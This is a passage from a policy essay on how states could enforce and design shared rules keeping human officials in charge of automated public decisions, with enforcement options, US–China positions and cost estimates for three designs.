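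The complaints in these cases came from drivers, campaigners and a trade union, and none came from a foreign government. The complainants had a reason to pursue the cases that another country's finance ministry would lack. An international rule would therefore probably work better if claimants and their organisations could enforce it in their own countries than if it relied on states to accuse each other.

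### Who could enforce a rule between states

| Enforcer | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission and EU Court of Justice | Require a member state to change its law, and fine it if it refuses | Slow, and limited to what EU law requires |
| Data-protection authorities | Demand records, order an agency to stop, and sometimes fine it | Too few staff to examine every agency |
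| European Court of Human Rights | Give a binding judgment against any of 46 states | Applicants must usually try their national courts first |
| Audit institutions and ombudsmen | Examine files and publish findings | Usually can't compel a change |
| Peer reviewers | Compare countries and criticise them | Depend on cooperation and embarrassment |
| States that set conditions | Withhold data, trade benefits or EU membership | Often harm themselves too |

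The EU has the strongest combination of ways to enforce such a rule. If Spain ignored Article 22 of the GDPR, a claimant could sue in a Spanish court, the data-protection authority could order the agency to stop, and the Commission could take Spain to the Court of Justice. Fines matter less for a public agency than for a company like Uber, because the GDPR lets each country decide whether its authority may fine public bodies, and such a fine only moves money from one public budget to another. An order to stop using the software would disrupt the agency much more, because it would suddenly need officials to do the work.

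The European Court of Human Rights covers more countries, including Britain and Türkiye, but it would first have to find a human-decision requirement in general rights such as privacy or a fair hearing. The Dutch SyRI case suggests that national judges can apply the same rights without waiting for the Strasbourg court. But their rulings apply only in their own countries, and a French or Polish judge might have accepted the secrecy that the Dutch court rejected.

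National audit offices are well placed to measure compliance because they already have access to public accounts and staff records. If they used the same sample size and the same kinds of test case, peer reviewers could compare results across countries without seeing claimants' files. This would make a false claim of compliance much harder to maintain, though it would not force a government to hire staff to review decisions.

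Outside pressure works best when a country wants something specific. EU candidates have to adopt EU law before they join, and the Dutch Treaty Database lists seven of them, including Albania and Ukraine, as signatories of the Framework Convention. The EU can ask candidates to adopt Article 22 and the AI Act, but it can hardly ask for stricter staffing than its own members accept. Once a candidate joins, the EU loses this leverage and the Commission has to rely on the courts.

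Countries can apply narrower pressure through data-sharing agreements. The European Data Protection Supervisor has called for comprehensive and effective safeguards in a planned EU–US framework agreement on personal data. Such an agreement could require an official to examine the evidence before refusing someone entry because of a match in the shared data. If the receiving country broke this condition, the sender could stop sharing data, though its own border officers would probably lose the other country's data in return. Trade sanctions are less suitable because they also burden the country that imposes them.

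### The United States and China

Which states would have to join depends on the decision. A country could keep officials in charge of disability claims whatever the United States and China did. Visas for engineers are different, because the United States competes for the same people. A promise about military administration would mean little unless both countries joined.

American policy already includes some of what a shared rule might require. Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does, not what it says* lists appeal to a human reviewer among agencies' duties for high-impact AI. The greater obstacle is the government's attitude to international commitments. It signed the Framework Convention under President Biden but has not ratified it. In a January 2026 memorandum published in the Federal Register, President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the Venice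 Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law.

According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the State Department called the bodies redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or contrary to American interests or sovereignty. The most significant entry on the list, according to Verfassungsblog, is the UN's climate convention, which Barrett used to show how a convention can attract almost every country by asking very little of them. Weak duties therefore may not be enough to keep the United States in a treaty. The administration was still reviewing other commitments, so the United States looks very unlikely to ratify the AI convention while this policy lasts.

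China took no part in negotiating the Framework Convention, so it could join only after the treaty is in force and if the parties unanimously agreed to invite it. Chinese law already limits automated decisions by letting people refuse some of them, including those of state bodies. Checking compliance would be the harder problem, because groups like those that challenged SyRI have far less freedom to sue the government in China.

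In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, in which Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue". On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

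Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the details come from a television interview. The Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is the more general statement that AI should remain "under human control".

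None of these accounts mentions civilian offices. Bessent also insisted the military promise had "nothing to do with competition". That is plausible for the decision to launch a major operation, which neither leader would want to hand over anyway. The promise gives no reason to think either would forgo savings in a tax or visa office for the other's sake. The dialogue could one day exchange figures on how agencies use AI, but in late 2026 it was no substitute for a treaty with inspections.

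### Would a regional club be enough?

For some decisions, states could manage without either power. A carmaker that wants a site inside the EU's single market may choose between Slovakia, Poland and Hungary, but a factory in Ohio would not meet its needs. If the three countries agreed on how officials decide permits, each would lose little to countries outside the agreement. In the two-state game, a member still benefited as long as outsiders made up less than half of its competition.

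To form this club, EU member states would need a new rule for the decisions over which they compete most directly, because Article 22 does not protect companies and the AI Act leaves most permits off its high-risk list. Nine or more states could adopt such a rule through enhanced cooperation, in fields where the EU has power to legislate. They would then have a common court without needing every government's support.

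A club is much less useful for skilled migration, where the main rival may be Canada or the United States, and useless for defence if the feared enemy stays outside. Other EU member states could join the club later, but countries that join the EU would not have to accept the rule, because enhanced cooperation binds only the member states that take part. Britain, Norway and Switzerland, which have similar administrations and close ties to the EU, would need a separate agreement with the club.

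### Three designs and what they would cost

States could reserve a short list of decisions for people, give everyone a right to human review, or set minimum staffing and time standards for all decisions. The table applies each design to the agency with 200,000 decisions. It assumes that software would refuse 80,000 of them, that a proper review takes 45 minutes, and that a reviewer costs €60,000 a year.

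| Design | Cases a person examines | Reviewers | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list, here covering 20,000 decisions | 20,000 | 10 | €600,000 |
| Right to human review, if 5 per cent of those refused ask | 4,000 | 2 | €120,000 |
| Minimum time for every decision | 200,000 | 100 | €6 million |

A short list might include refusing or ending a benefit someone lives on, deporting a person, or removing a child from a family. It would concentrate officials where mistakes do the most harm, and the agency in the example could staff it with its ten existing reviewers. The list should name specific decisions, because agencies can reclassify their systems to avoid a vague category such as "high-impact". It also needs a minimum review time, because at 4.5 minutes per case a single reviewer could sign all 20,000 cases.

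The difficulty is agreeing on the list. Governments would probably leave out whatever they most wanted to automate, and anything left out would have no protection. A list without factory permits, for example, would do nothing about competition for investors.

A universal right to review is cheaper and covers decisions that nobody thought to list, but its cost depends on how many people use it. If 30 per cent of those refused asked for a review, the agency would need 12 reviewers instead of two, so it would have a reason to hide the offer at the bottom of a letter. Inspectors could check the wording and compare the rate of requests with the error rate in a random sample of decisions. Even if every agency complied, software could make the initial decision in all 200,000 cases, so a country that kept officials in charge would remain at almost the same disadvantage.

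Minimum standards for every decision would reduce that disadvantage most, because they directly limit the savings a rival could make. They are also the easiest to check from budgets. But they would make officials spend time approving parking permits and benefits that nobody disputes, at €30 per decision in the example. A strict time standard limited to the short list would avoid most of this waste and could still be verified.

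### Sovereignty, scarce officials and faster decisions

A government may object that how many officials it employs is its own business. The objection has some legal basis even in the EU, because the treaty power to support national administrations does not allow the EU to harmonise national laws. The EU would have to base staffing rules on another power, such as the one over data protection, and governments would probably challenge that. Having national auditors do the inspections would make the rule less intrusive, but a government that appoints the auditors could weaken the rule more easily.

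Poorer states have a stronger objection, the cost of human review. The South African grant was meant for about 18.3 million people and was worth about $276 a year to each. Spending 45 minutes on each person's claim once would occupy about 9,150 reviewers for a year, if each worked 1,500 hours. The money spent on reviewers might do more good as grants. A rule that ignored this cost would exclude poorer countries or lead them to promise reviews they couldn't carry out.

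The same case shows why exempting poorer states would be wrong, since people with almost no income were often left with only an automated decision and an online appeal. A shared rule could let software approve claims, give poorer states longer to comply, and apply first to people who lose a benefit they already receive. Richer members could pay for some of the reviewers. They would have reason to do so if they feared competition from the poorer state, but very little if the decisions affected only that state's own poor.

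Many citizens would also rather have a quick answer than a human one. Letting software approve claims would spare people with straightforward cases the wait, but people whose claims the software would refuse would still have to wait. If the agency receives 20,000 such cases a year but has staff to review only 15,000, its backlog grows by 5,000 every year, and a minimum review time prevents staff from clearing it by rushing.

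A rule could therefore combine the minimum time with a deadline and require the agency to pay the benefit provisionally if no official has decided by then. The disability claimant could pay her rent while she waited. The agency would lose money on claims it later refused, which would give the finance ministry a reason to hire enough reviewers.
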